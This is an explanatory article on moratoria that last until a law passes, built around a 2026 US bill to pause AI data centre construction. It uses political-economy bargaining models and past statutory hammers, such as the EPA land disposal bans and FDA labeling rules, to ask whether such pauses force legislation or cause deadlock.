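# Pauses That Last Until a Law Passes: How to Force Legislation Without Deadlock

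## What "until a law passes" means in a pause

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, the large computing facilities where they train and run AI models, until Congress passes further laws on AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the bill on 25 March 2026. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced the U.S. House's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 24 June, with the same moratorium and conditions for ending it.

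The bill is an example of a pause trigger, a clause that starts a halt to an activity and states what ends it. In this case, the halt ends when another law passes. Supporters expect a costly halt to push lawmakers into writing rules they would otherwise put off. Sceptics expect the halt to stay in place while lawmakers go on disagreeing. Both expectations depend on how the clause is worded.

### The bill and its progress

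Under the bill, an AI data centre is a facility that stands on one site or on connected sites, has a single owner or operator (or several under common control), and meets either a use test or an equipment test. A facility meets the use test if companies develop or run AI models there "at scale". It meets the equipment test if its peak load is above 20 megawatts, roughly the average draw of 16,000 American homes, and it either has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. A smaller site could still meet the use test, but the bill does not define "at scale", so the minimum size is unclear.

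From the day of enactment, construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" means that half-finished projects would stop too.

Work can then resume only after Congress enacts one or more laws that "ensure" a list of outcomes, and a provision in those laws expressly ends the moratorium. The laws must ensure that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe and effective. They must also ensure that workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses to AI and spread the companies' wealth. Any data centre that a company builds afterwards must not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or the climate, or take government subsidies. It must create union jobs, and the communities it affects must have the power to reject it. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of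 the bill, gives a looser version in which the later legislation must include these items but "is not limited to" them, a phrase that does not appear in the bill.

The bill has more support in the House than in the Senate. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026), a page from a legislation-tracking service, still listed Sanders as the only sponsor, and his bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee. The House version began with nine cosponsors and had 14 by then, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). It was in both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee.

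Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterm elections. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also called for a moratorium of some kind that month, Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported.

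Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs House Energy and Commerce, was still firmly against a pause on 18 November, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy*. The Democratic leadership had not embraced one by the summer either. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, found the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, keeping his distance. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 dies and must be reintroduced. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a similar proposal in the next Congress but told Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, that its prospects were unclear. President Trump, whose administration has promoted data centres, will still be in office and able to veto a bill.

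### The parts of a pause trigger

Every pause trigger has to settle the same handful of matters, even if the drafters settle some of them by leaving them out.

| Part | What it settles | In the moratorium bill |
|---|---|---|
| Halted activity | What people must stop doing | Building or upgrading AI data centres, including work under way |
| Default | The rule that applies if nobody reaches a decision | The ban continues |
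| Release condition | The event that ends the pause | Laws that ensure the listed outcomes and expressly end the moratorium |
| Who can meet it | Whose agreement that event needs | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto |
| Clock | When somebody has to act | No deadline for Congress; the Energy Department reports every quarter |
| Backstop date | When the pause ends or changes form even with the condition unmet | None |
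| Enforcement | Who checks, and what a breach costs | The Energy Department, with subpoenas, inspections and conditions on future permits; no fines |

The bill's biggest change would be to the default. Construction now continues if Congress does nothing, but once the bill became law, it would stay stopped. Political scientists call the default the reversion point, because policy returns to it when talks fail. They call the people whose agreement a new law needs veto players. In the United States these are usually the president, a majority of the House and any 41 senators acting together, because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would need to get past all of them to start the pause, and anyone who later wanted to end it would need to do the same.

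Enforcement gets less attention than release conditions, but the pressure a pause creates depends on how well it is enforced. Under this bill, the Energy Department could find out who was building. The only sanction in the text is to make future permits depend on compliance, and state and local authorities issue most of the permits a data centre needs. The government could perhaps ask a court to order a builder to stop. Still, a company that expected a weak response might keep building, and it would then have little reason to want a new law.

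### Pauses that end by a law, a rule, a finding or a date

The bill's findings include two pauses of other types. In an open letter of March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and business figures asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". A pause that ends on a set date needs nobody's agreement to finish, and everyone can plan around it, though the words "at least" weaken this by setting only a minimum. A later call, from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. That pause would end when someone determined that these conditions had been met, but the call does not name a person or body who could declare that scientists agree.

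Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has used a still looser condition. *Representative Pallone*, a Food & Water Watch petition thanking him for his stand, quotes him as wanting a national moratorium "until we can find a way to ensure they don't harm" the country's air, water and power bills. "We" could be Congress, an agency or the industry. That wording is adequate for a speech, but a court could not apply it. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia has proposed a more workable finding for a pause in his state, according to Newsweek. The pause would lift one project at a time, for projects that do not raise water or electricity bills, do not pollute and involve no secret deals. An official would still have to judge each project, but a developer could get out of the pause by changing its plans, without waiting for the legislature.

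A pause can also end when a regulator issues a rule. This takes far fewer people than passing a law, often just one agency, but agencies can stall and opponents can challenge the rule in court. The moratorium bill has a condition partly of this kind in its section on exports. It would bar sales of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work elsewhere, to any country without "statutes or regulations" comparable to the laws on the bill's list, so a foreign regulator's rule could satisfy it. The ban would end country by country, with no express termination needed. The bill therefore has a relatively easy exit for foreign buyers and a hard one for American builders, though the outcomes on the list are equally demanding in both cases.

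### How much the words "until a law passes" add

Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office calls the measure a "temporary prohibition" in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), but in law it would be as permanent as any other statute. A one-line act banning the construction of AI data centres would also last until Congress passed a law to remove it, as would any other statutory ban without an end date.

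The list of outcomes also adds less than it seems to, because one Congress cannot bind the next. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature, and American courts have kept to that principle for ordinary legislation ever since. A later Congress could end the moratorium with a single sentence, perhaps in an annual spending bill, and do nothing about jobs, electricity bills or product approval. The moratorium's terms would still require the pause, since no law had ensured the listed outcomes, but the newer law would prevail and construction could restart the next day.

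The Supreme Court has considered a rule similar to the express-termination requirement. Under an 1871 statute, repealing a criminal law leaves the penalties for earlier offences in place unless the repealing act expressly provides otherwise. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Court held that a later Congress could apply lighter sentences to earlier offences without an express statement if its intention was clear enough. By the same reasoning, a future Congress could end the moratorium without using the words the present Congress required.

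The express-termination clause prevents the pause from ending in other ways. If the bill had only its list of conditions, the pause would end automatically once Congress's AI laws satisfied them. Builders and opponents would dispute whether that had happened, and a judge would have to decide whether a statute "ensures" that workers benefit from AI. The clause avoids that lawsuit. It also means that an AI law that never mentions the moratorium leaves it in place, though courts would probably reach that result anyway, since they are reluctant to treat a new law as repealing an old one by implication. The bill also gives the Energy Secretary no power to grant waivers, but a plain ban with the same omission would be just as strict.

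The rest of the effect is political. The list publicly states what the sponsors want in return for lifting the ban, and a member who voted for it would have to explain a later vote for a one-sentence repeal. That may matter a good deal to members from districts where data centres are unpopular, but it would matter much less to a new majority that had campaigned against the ban.

### Expiring permissions and continuing prohibitions

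A pause that lasts until a law passes differs from a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Both are supposed to make lawmakers come back to a subject. But legislatures usually attach sunsets to powers and permissions, such as an agency's authority to collect certain records, so officials lose that authority if lawmakers miss the date. When lawmakers fail to meet a pause's condition, the prohibition stays in place and nothing visibly changes.

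A sunset creates a forcing event, a date on which inaction suddenly has serious consequences, so leaders can schedule votes and negotiations around it. With an open-ended pause, the consequences start on the first day and build gradually, so there is no week in which failing to act is much worse than the week before. A builder with an idle site loses money every month, while a senator from a state with no data centres may never be affected.

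When a sunset applies to a prohibition, a missed date has the opposite effect, because the ban lapses and the activity becomes legal again. A pause with a backstop date works the same way. If the moratorium bill had such a date, supporters of the ban would need a majority to extend it, whereas under the present text opponents need a majority to end it.

### Speed or stalemate

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez describe the bill as a way to slow AI down so that democracy can catch up. This claim is modest because it could be true even if Congress worked no faster than before, as long as the ban slowed the industry.

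Some also predict that a pause would speed up legislation. Opponents of AI regulation now get their way whenever Congress does nothing, but during a pause they would lose money on land, equipment and loans for sites they could not finish. On this view, they would stop fighting legislation and start lobbying for a version they could live with. Pallone has used the same logic as a threat. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026), a July report on his plans for a Democratic House, describes his position as guardrails for the industry or a halt to construction.

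The prediction of stalemate rests on the ban's supporters. The pause already suits them, so they can reject any replacement that falls short of what they want, and 41 of them in the Senate would be enough to block it. A recent bill shows the risk. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have required states to consider standards for dividing up the cost of data centres' electricity. Trump said he would have signed it, Newsweek reported. Senate Democrats blocked it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless", according to Edwards. Blocking it had a downside for them, because data centres kept going up without even those weak rules. Under a moratorium, blocking it would have kept every site closed.

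A defender of the pause can answer that if their sites had been closed, the companies and their allies would have offered something better than the Ratepayer Protection Act. That is plausible, but a pause probably also makes its supporters hold out for more. Which effect is larger depends on the particular veto players and how much each of them loses from the halt.

Congress can also act without a pause. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a large energy and infrastructure bill with a provision that would make developers pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The vote was procedural, and the provision covers only one item on the moratorium bill's list, but no ban was in force to pressure senators. They voted days after midterms in which ten states had 41 ballot measures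 on data centres. Edwards notes that voters in all but one of those states backed some restriction. If a moratorium had been in place that autumn, its supporters would have had good reason to credit it for the vote.

A long pause is also hard to interpret. It may last for years because lawmakers are slow to reach a deal that all the veto players would eventually accept, which is delay. It may also last because no such deal exists, which is deadlock, and then more time will not help. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know what each blocking group would accept.

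## When a costly default produces a law and when it does not

A group that can block a law compares it with the rule that would apply without it. If that default gets worse, the group may accept a law it used to refuse. Economists and political scientists have modelled this kind of bargaining since the 1970s. Some models deal with which laws can pass against a given default, and others with how long agreement takes.

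### Take-it-or-leave-it votes on school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a town where an agenda setter, such as a school board, proposes a budget and the residents can only vote yes or no. They assumed the agenda setter wanted the largest budget it could get. If the residents vote no, spending falls to a default that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's amount.

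Suppose the middle voter wants to spend $10 million and minds overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the default is zero, this voter will approve anything up to $20 million, because spending $10 million too much is no worse to them than closing the schools. If the default is $6 million, the limit drops to $14 million. At a default of $10 million or more, the board cannot win any increase. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that, as long as the default is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it never leads to a smaller budget and often leads to a bigger one. They also reached the "seemingly perverse" conclusion that most voters may be better off if the board can levy some tax without asking them, because a lost vote would then do less damage and the board could not use that damage as a threat.

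Before 1987, an Oregon school district that lost its budget vote often had little or nothing to spend. From 1987 to 1990, it could keep at least the previous year's budget, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this milder default sharply limited school boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with what would happen if they voted no.

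A bad default therefore helps to get something passed, but the terms tend to favour whoever writes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal saw the same problem in the sunset bills before Congress in the 1970s. They suggested that an agency running a programme too important to lose could use the threat of expiry to get more money. During a halt to data centre construction, whoever controlled the replacement bill would have a similar advantage. But a replacement bill has to get past several groups that want different things, whereas a school board needs only a majority of voters.

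### Pivots and the gridlock interval

The standard model of that problem in the U.S. Congress comes from *Pivotal Politics*, by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel. In this model, the most important votes are those of the legislators who can end a filibuster or override a veto, whom Krehbiel calls pivots.

In the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik describes the order in which lawmakers act. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or leaves the default in place. The senator who would cast the 60th vote to end debate then decides whether the bill goes ahead. The president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto. The legislators whose votes decide whether debate ends or a veto is overridden are called pivots. If a pivot prefers the default to every bill that the median legislator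 prefers to it, the default stays. The range of defaults that cannot be changed is called the gridlock interval, and it widens as the pivots get further apart.

Family leave is one of Magazinnik's examples. The median legislator wanted a more generous policy than the existing one. The president and the legislator whose vote would have decided an override wanted less, so the policy stayed where it was. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992. Bill Clinton signed one weeks after taking office in 1993, although the old policy burdened its opponents about as much as it had under Bush.

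Krehbiel's account also explains why gridlock is common even when one party holds Congress and the presidency, and why laws that do pass usually have large bipartisan majorities. Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, but the 60-vote rule and a Republican president could still leave a wide gridlock interval on AI.

### A worked example on a scale from 0 to 10

Let 0 stand for no rules on an activity and 10 for a full halt. The median legislator writes the bill and would like a policy of 4. Two veto players must also agree to any change, a lenient one at 1 and a strict one at 7. Each prefers the policy nearer their own position.

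| Default | Policies both veto players would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | A law at 2 |
| 1 | 1 only | Stuck |
| 6 | 6 only | Stuck |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | A law at 6 |
| 10 | 4 to 10 | A law at 4 |

Take the full halt first. It is three steps from the strict player's position of 7, so that player accepts anything between 4 and 10. The lenient player is nine steps away and accepts anything on the scale. The median legislator can therefore propose a law just above 4, and everyone prefers it to the halt. (At exactly 4 the strict player would be indifferent, so the laws in the table's last column are a hair inside the limit.)

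At a default of 1, the lenient player already has its ideal policy and refuses every change. At a mild pause of 6, the median legislator and the lenient player would both prefer a looser law, but the strict player refuses because 6 is only one step from its position and any looser law would be further away. Every default from 1 to 7 is stuck because any change would move the policy further from either the lenient or the strict player's position.

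A compromise pause, with generous exceptions or weak enforcement, may fail to produce a law. It may be a 10 on paper but a 6 in practice, which is strict enough to annoy its opponents but comfortable enough for its supporters to keep. People who want strict rules should also be careful about asking for a full halt. The strict player gets a law at 6 when the default is 8, but at 4 when the default is 10, because that player also wants to escape a full halt.

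The result changes quickly if the strict player gets stricter. With that player at 8, the full halt leads to a law at 6. At 9 it leads to a law at 8, and at 10 no law passes and the halt stays in place. The sponsors of the moratorium bill may well be at 10, but they do not have a veto by themselves. In the Senate, the strict veto player would be the 41st senator counting from the strict end. Much of the disagreement about whether the moratorium would force a law is about how that senator feels about a lasting halt.

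The example begins with the halt already in force, but the same model implies that a legislature would seldom need to impose it. Moving policy from 1 to 10 requires everyone with a veto to prefer 10, so all of their positions must be above the midpoint, 5.5. But people with those views could pass the median legislator's preferred law straight away, so they would gain nothing by starting a pause and then bargaining their way out. A pause makes more sense if the detailed law will take a long time to write, if supporters expect to lose seats before they finish it, or if someone outside the legislature imposes the halt, such as a court or the voters in a referendum.

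### What lies beneath a temporary law

The legal scholar Jason Oh applied this reasoning to laws that expire, in areas such as taxes, gun control and homeland security. In *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015), he argues that the chance of renewal depends on the permanent policy that comes back into force when the temporary law runs out.

Suppose a temporary law sets policy at 4 on the same scale. If the permanent policy that returns when it expires is a full halt, everyone has a reason to renew the law, because letting it lapse would move policy to 10. If the permanent policy is 1, the lenient player waits for the expiry date, and the law lapses even though 4 is the median legislator's ideal policy.

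The argument applies both to temporary halts and to temporary exemptions from a halt. When a one-year halt expires, today's loose rules return, so its opponents need only wait out the year. A moratorium without an end date is itself the permanent policy, so it would return when a two-year exemption expired. Congress would probably renew that exemption repeatedly, and the halt might never return even though it stayed on the books.

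Oh's later article, *Will Tax Reform Be Stable?*, finds that lawmakers are more likely to reverse politically extreme policies than moderate ones. A full halt would be an extreme policy in most legislatures, which makes it useful for forcing a law but also makes lawmakers likely to repeal it outright.

### How long the two sides hold out

The models so far identify the laws that can pass, but they assume that the parties settle at once. If the alternative is a full halt, both veto players would accept any law between 4 and 10. Within that range, the lenient player prefers 4 and the strict player prefers 7, so each may hold out for better terms.

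Economists call this a war of attrition. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses the idea to explain why governments put off dealing with large deficits and high inflation even when everyone agrees that taxes must rise. Each group hopes that another will give in and pay the larger share of the increase. In the model, a group knows its own cost of waiting but can only guess at its rival's. It holds out until the cost of waiting another instant equals the chance that the rival gives in during that instant, multiplied by what the group would gain if the rival did.

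In the simplest case, the two sides are identical and know it. Each side loses *c* per month of waiting and gains *g* if it wins rather than concedes. If the rival has a chance *h* of conceding in a given month, the expected gain from waiting that month is *h* × *g*. If this were larger than *c*, both sides would wait forever, and if it were smaller, both would concede immediately. The two are equal when *h* = *c*/*g*, so each side concedes at that rate.

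With *g* = 24 and *c* = 2, each side has a one-in-12 chance of conceding in any month. The chance that at least one does is about one in six, and the expected wait is 6 months. Doubling the monthly cost *c* to 4 cuts the expected wait to 3 months. Actual waits vary widely, and with an average of 6 months, about 14% of stand-offs would last more than a year.

In this model, a harsher pause ends sooner, but each side's total expected loss is still 12, either 2 a month for 6 months or 4 a month for 3. Reducing *g* does lower the total. If the proposed law splits the burden more evenly, so that losing is only 12 worse than winning, the wait falls to 3 months with no increase in the monthly loss, and the total loss halves. In Alesina and Drazen's fuller model, too, a more uneven split of the burden means a later settlement. They also found that stand-offs last longer when people adapt to them.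 An AI company could adapt by moving its construction abroad or getting more work out of its existing sites, which would lower its own *c*.

If a pause costs its supporters nothing, they have no reason to concede. The companies then do best by giving in at once, as long as the supporters' terms are better for them than an endless halt. A one-sided pause could therefore produce a quick law close to what the supporters want. If the terms are no better than the halt, the companies have no reason to concede either, and the halt goes on. The companies' losses also speed up a law only to the extent that legislators feel them, through donors, jobs at home or share prices.

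The historical evidence for the model comes mostly from public finance. In the autumn of 1922, France's finance minister proposed a 20% increase in income tax across the board. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes and Socialists wanted a levy on capital, so both voted against it. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and money left the country. Raymond Poincaré stabilised the franc in 1926 with a programme quite similar to the one he had tried in 1924. Alesina and Drazen take this as typical of a war of attrition, in which time and losses make people accept terms they once rejected.

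But the right had also consolidated its power by 1926, and a change in who holds the veto could explain the same outcome. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found, in a large sample of countries, that stabilisations were more likely during crises, just after a new government took office, and under governments that had large majorities or faced few constraints. The finding about crises fits the idea that pain speeds up agreement, but the other findings fit Krehbiel's model at least as well. They suggest that an election during a pause may do as much to produce a law as the pause itself.

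### When today's law becomes tomorrow's default

Most laws stay in force until somebody changes them, so a deal also sets the default for the next round of bargaining. David Baron's *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (1996) was one of the first papers to model this. In the model, a legislator proposing a policy has to consider how it will limit later proposers, and over time policy moves toward what the median legislator wants.

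Parties may refuse a deal that would suit them for now if it would become the new default. Say the default is 7 and the strict player would accept 5 this year because of a temporary electricity shortage, which data centres could help to relieve by financing new power plants. The lenient player would block any return to 7 once the shortage was over, so the strict player may refuse to move. Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, found that the fear of such a lock-in can make parties with very similar preferences behave as if they strongly disagreed, and that very patient parties can reach complete gridlock. In their model, an automatic sunset that returns policy to a fixed default generally makes the parties better off, because they can agree to a temporary change without giving up their position for good.

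People who want more regulation have a related reason to turn down small gains. Suppose a reformer at 8 faces a default of 0 and a veto player at 1, who will be replaced in two years by one at 3. The reformer can get a law at 2 today. But with 2 as the new default, the next veto player would accept nothing above 4, whereas they would accept 6 if the default were still 0. The reformer therefore gets a stricter law by waiting. Buisseret and Bernhardt studied this choice in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, for cases where nobody is sure who will hold power later. In their model, proposers hold back when the future proposer and veto player are likely to agree with each other, either for reform or against it. A Democrat who expects a friendly president in 2029 could have this reason to reject a weak AI law in 2027, with or without a pause.

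Lasting defaults can also help. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan, 2014) compares spending programmes that continue until someone changes them with programmes that legislators must fund afresh. The continuing kind can leave both parties better off if they are patient, not too far apart and often swap places in power, because it gives each party some protection when out of office. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025), two players repeatedly divide a prize. Each can commit in advance to a demand, and incompatible demands destroy that round's prize. Patient players can settle on equal shares in almost every round if the last division becomes the next default. If the default changes regardless of what they do, a player who commits to any demand always demands everything. Pei proves only that equal shares are possible,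 so fear of setting a bad precedent could still prevent them.

### Bargaining up to a deadline

None of this gives the parties a deadline. Laboratory experiments suggest that people use most of the time they get. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker had pairs of people bargain by computer over how to share lottery tickets for a prize. If a pair had not agreed when the time ran out, neither person got anything. A large share of the agreements came in the last few seconds, and some pairs missed the deadline, although any split would have been better than nothing.

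Two strangers with a few lottery tickets are very different from a legislature, but the result adds to the doubt about pauses that lack a forcing event. An open-ended halt does spare lawmakers the risk of missing a deadline, at least in the sense that they can still pass a law the next day.

A deadline can also shift power to whoever controls the proposals. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) modelled a leader who makes one proposal per round for a fixed number of rounds. Voters choose between each proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round.

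| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | A | B | C | D |
| Voter 1 | D | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Voter 3 | C | D | A | B |

The default is D, and every voter prefers D to A. With three rounds, the leader still gets A by proposing C, then B, then A. Voters 1 and 3 accept C in the first round because they can see that rejecting it would leave the leader two more proposals, enough to reach B, and they prefer A to B. Voters make the same comparison in the remaining rounds.

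Ali and colleagues show that the leader always gets their favourite policy in this way, given enough rounds, if for every other policy there is an alternative that both the leader and a majority prefer. This condition usually holds when a bill covers three or more separate issues or includes money to hand out, but it usually fails on a single scale like the one from 0 to 10. When there is money to hand out, the result also requires that no individual has a veto, so a president whose vetoes Congress cannot override would limit the leader a good deal. Other economists have found that leaders have much less control when talks can go on for ever. Adding a backstop date to a pause would therefore strengthen the committee chairs and party leaders who write the replacement, as well as speed things up.

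### Where real legislatures depart from the models

Magazinnik lists four assumptions of Krehbiel's model that might not hold, and Congress often violates all four. The model assumes that any member can get a proposal to the floor, that parties do not matter, that all policies fall on a single scale, and that nobody trades votes for local spending.

The first may be the most important for a pause. In the worked example, the median legislator writes the bill, but in the House, the majority leadership and the Rules Committee largely decide what gets a vote. A leader at 10 could keep a full halt in place by never scheduling a vote on the law at 4, even though both veto players would vote for it. Jim McGovern, who wants Congress to pass the moratorium, is in line to chair the Rules Committee in January. A majority of House members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but members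 of the leader's own party are usually reluctant to sign one.

Side deals, by contrast, can help a law pass. A strict senator who would never accept looser AI rules alone might accept them together with money for the electricity grid or for displaced workers. Legislators who cannot agree to replace a default when they bargain over one issue may agree when they bargain over several, and the moratorium bill's conditions, from product safety to union jobs, include many things they could trade.

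The models also assume that lawmakers care only about the final policy. But some would rather keep fighting over a halt than vote for a compromise they privately prefer, because their voters reward the fight. The importance of each pivot has also changed over time. Senators rarely used the filibuster before the 1970s, so it explains little about which laws passed then. The simple versions of the models also assume that everyone knows what everyone else will accept, but real negotiators have reasons to exaggerate. A blocking group that says it can live with a permanent halt may be at 10, or it may be at 7 and hoping for a better offer.

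## Penalty defaults and the deadlines set for agencies

Contracts leave gaps, and courts fill them with default rules. The usual advice was to choose the term most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term the parties would dislike, which they called a penalty default. Negotiators who might otherwise hide what they know would then have a reason to speak up and write their own term.

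In American sales law, for example, a court will supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves the price out, but it will usually refuse to enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. Buyers and sellers can easily write down a quantity, whereas a judge would have to guess at it later. Ayres and Gertner read *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, similarly. A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. This rule gives a miller with a lot at stake a reason to tell the carrier beforehand, so that the carrier can take more care or charge more. Eric Posner disputed the theory in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), arguing that the standard examples have other explanations.

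Even if Ayres and Gertner are right about contracts, penalty defaults are harder to use in politics. A senator who wants to replace a default needs dozens of colleagues to agree, while a buyer and a seller need only each other's agreement. Congress can also repeal any default it has created, whereas a buyer and a seller cannot change the court's rule.

### What negotiators need besides a threat

A task force of the American Political Science Association applied the idea to legislatures in *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin, 2013). It defined a penalty default as a penalty that all parties want to avoid and that takes effect if they do not agree by a certain time. The data centre moratorium fits this definition poorly because it has no deadline and some of its supporters would be content for the halt to continue.

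Much of the task force's evidence came from Europe. In the Nordic countries, national associations of employers and unions negotiate much of labour and social policy, and the government can threaten to step in if they fail. German governments find that threat harder to make, because Germans expect policy to be made at the lowest possible level. Cathie Jo Martin's later version of the argument, in *Negotiating Political Agreements*, includes an American example. Water users around Los Angeles negotiated over their shared groundwater while the California Supreme Court threatened them with a penalty default. In each case, the threat came from a government or court with power over the negotiators.

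Mansbridge and Martin list three other conditions that help negotiators. They need facts from a source that both sides accept, because people tend to read evidence in their own favour. They need to deal with each other repeatedly, so that lying now would hurt them later. They also need privacy. A party may offer an unpopular concession only in return for something it cares about more, and if only the concession leaks, the deal may collapse. Henry Waxman, a Democrat who negotiated a pesticide law with the Republican Thomas Bliley, said each had trusted the other not to reveal what he had been willing to give up.

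Congress has trouble with all of these. Sarah Binder and Frances Lee, who wrote the task force's chapter on deal-making in Congress, found that members cite neutral experts' findings when they like the results and discount the findings otherwise. Term limits for committee chairs break up working relationships. Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, doubted that the advice was practical. He noted in Roll Call's *Is Negotiating Political Agreement a Lost Art?* that the rules allow closed committee meetings only for sensitive national security matters, and that members squeeze their work into three-day weeks.

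Binder and Lee concluded that penalty defaults only sometimes work on Congress. Members act if they expect voters to blame them for the penalty, but may not if the blame falls on Congress as a whole, as happened with the automatic budget cuts Congress designed in 2011 to pressure itself into a deal.

### The ban on burying hazardous waste

Congress has also used penalty defaults to push agencies to act. A statutory hammer is a strict rule that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. Wu (2025) points out in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* that nobody has to sue to trigger it.

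By 1984, many members of Congress distrusted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose head had resigned the year before during a scandal over its toxic waste programme. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of that year set at least 44 deadlines for the agency, according to Mastrodimos (2023). The deadlines for land disposal were backed by a "hammer", an eventual ban on burying any waste for which EPA had not issued a treatment standard. If EPA issued the standard in time, companies could keep burying the waste once they had treated it to that standard.

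Congress put the most dangerous or widespread wastes first and split the rest into three groups, known as the "thirds". The dates of the first four rules below come from a list reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, and the date of the fifth comes from an EPA (1990) press release.

| Wastes | Deadline | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Published 7 November 1986 |
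| "California list" (wastes that California already restricted) | 8 July 1987 | Published 8 July 1987 |
| First third | 8 August 1988 | Published 17 August, effective from 8 August |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Published 23 June, effective from 8 June |
| Last third | 8 May 1990 | Issued 8 May 1990 |

EPA had a rule for each deadline, but the rules left some wastes in the first third without standards. Those wastes fell under a milder penalty that the law set for the first two thirds, which EPA called the "soft hammer". Until May 1990, companies could keep putting a waste without a standard into landfills if the site met certain technical requirements and they certified that they had no practical way to treat it. In May 1990 the penalty became a total ban, and EPA finished the remaining standards the same day.

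EPA could also postpone a ban for up to two years if the country had too little capacity to treat the waste, and it did so several times. Without these postponements, the hammer might have shut factories that had nowhere to send their waste.

At least one of the rules was too weak. Wastes that count as hazardous because of a property such as being corrosive or easy to ignite may also contain other toxic substances. Chemical Waste Management, a disposal company, challenged the 1990 standards for these wastes, and the court ruled that treatment had to deal with the other substances too. EPA had to reconsider its standards, according to its *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*.

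The same law had no hammer for wastes that EPA listed after 1984. EPA had six months to set a standard for them, but no ban followed if it was late. EPA missed those deadlines. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued, and the agency agreed to a new schedule in a court-enforceable settlement. EPA dealt with this backlog, and with the court's ruling on the 1990 standards, in four rules issued between 1991 and 1998.

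The comparison is unusually good because the agency, the law and the engineering were much the same. It is not a clean experiment, though, because EPA had between two and five and a half years for the older wastes, and six months may have been too short.

### When the agency's own draft is the penalty

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 used a different hammer provision. It gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 24 months, until 8 November 1992, to issue final rules for new food labels. If the FDA missed the deadline, its proposed rules would become final unchanged.

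The FDA missed the deadline by about two months. The Department of Agriculture, which regulates meat labels, had objected to how the FDA wanted labels to explain a food's place in a daily diet. President George H. W. Bush settled the dispute in early December, and the final rules appeared in January 1993. The proposals had become final in the meantime, but the new rules replaced them before companies had to comply.

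The FDA finished two months late, which was still fast for a job of that size. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, concluded that the hammer pushed the FDA to settle the main questions. The hammer also strengthened the agency against food companies and against its opponents elsewhere in the executive branch. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a school board has to offer voters something they prefer to the default. The FDA, by contrast, had written the default itself, so anyone who blocked its final rules would get its draft.

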